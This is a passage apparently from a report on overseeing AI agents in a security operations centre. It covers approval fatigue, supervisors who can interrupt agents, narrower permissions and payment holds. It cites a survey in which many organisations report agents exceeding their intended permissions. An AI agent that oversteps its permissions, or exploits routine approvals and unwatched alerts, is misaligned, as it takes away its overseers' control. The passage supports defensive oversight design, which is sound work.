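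These studies suggest that approval can easily become routine when requests are frequent and hard to understand. A SOC may do better, because its analysts are trained to be suspicious and ideally see fewer requests. It should still test its analysts, for example by inserting a harmless but clearly improper request among the real ones each week and recording how many refuse it. The request should describe the likely effect, such as "send 4,000 customer records to a new address", alongside the command.

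Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals by the same person. Both would be easy to adopt in a SOC. If reviewers still approved the planted requests, the company would have good reason to replace some approvals with automatic limits.

### Human supervision with the power to interrupt

A company can also let an agent work without asking for approval while a person watches and can stop it at any time. This avoids hundreds of small requests and lets the supervisor concentrate on odd behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more. Some people evidently supervise more actively when they approve fewer actions individually, but the records don't show whether they interrupted the right ones.

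In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Developers usually know the project their agents are working on, whereas an analyst may have to watch dozens of agents doing unfamiliar jobs. Ten agents each taking 160 actions an hour would produce a new action about every two seconds.

The power to interrupt works best with alerts that direct the supervisor to one agent, because a supervisor can't interrupt activity that nobody has noticed. AISI's one-hour response began with such an alert, but the agents had already been active for more than two days.

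This arrangement suits work in which harm builds slowly and someone is always on duty. If either condition is missing, the company needs an automatic hold as a backup.

### Permissions that leave less to alerts

Tighter permissions reduce L, and so reduce the need to act before a human review. Suppose that limiting the sales agent to the records of customers with meetings that day cuts the harm during a 30-minute review from $18,000 to $1,800. If a wrongful stop costs $2,000, the threshold for stopping the agent automatically rises from 10% to about 53%. The SOC can then wait for a person to review many cases that would otherwise have needed an automatic stop.

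Restricting an agent's permissions works even if an alert is wrong or nobody reads it. If an agent isn't permitted to send data outside the company and has no other route, no analyst has to stop an upload. Slankamenac applies the same principle to defensive agents. An agent whose prompt tells it not to disable privileged accounts without approval will probably obey, but he would withhold that permission until someone has approved the action. This also limits what an attacker can do by misleading the agent.

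Existing permissions often don't keep agents within their intended limits. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells a security platform for AI, commissioned the survey. Many organisations may have intended a limit but never enforced it technically.

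Limits that are too tight also stop legitimate work every day, while a false alert stops it only occasionally. If the sales agent can't read an old account that a salesperson needs, the salesperson may give the agent broader access or use an unapproved one. Companies also can't always predict which permissions an agent will need. They could start with narrow access and grant more for a single task, with an expiry time so that a mistaken grant doesn't become permanent.

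Even narrow permissions leave room for misuse. An agent that needs to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one, so the company might set a payment limit, delay payments to new accounts and send those payments to a person for approval. The delay causes few problems for most invoices and gives the reviewer time to check the payment before the money is sent.
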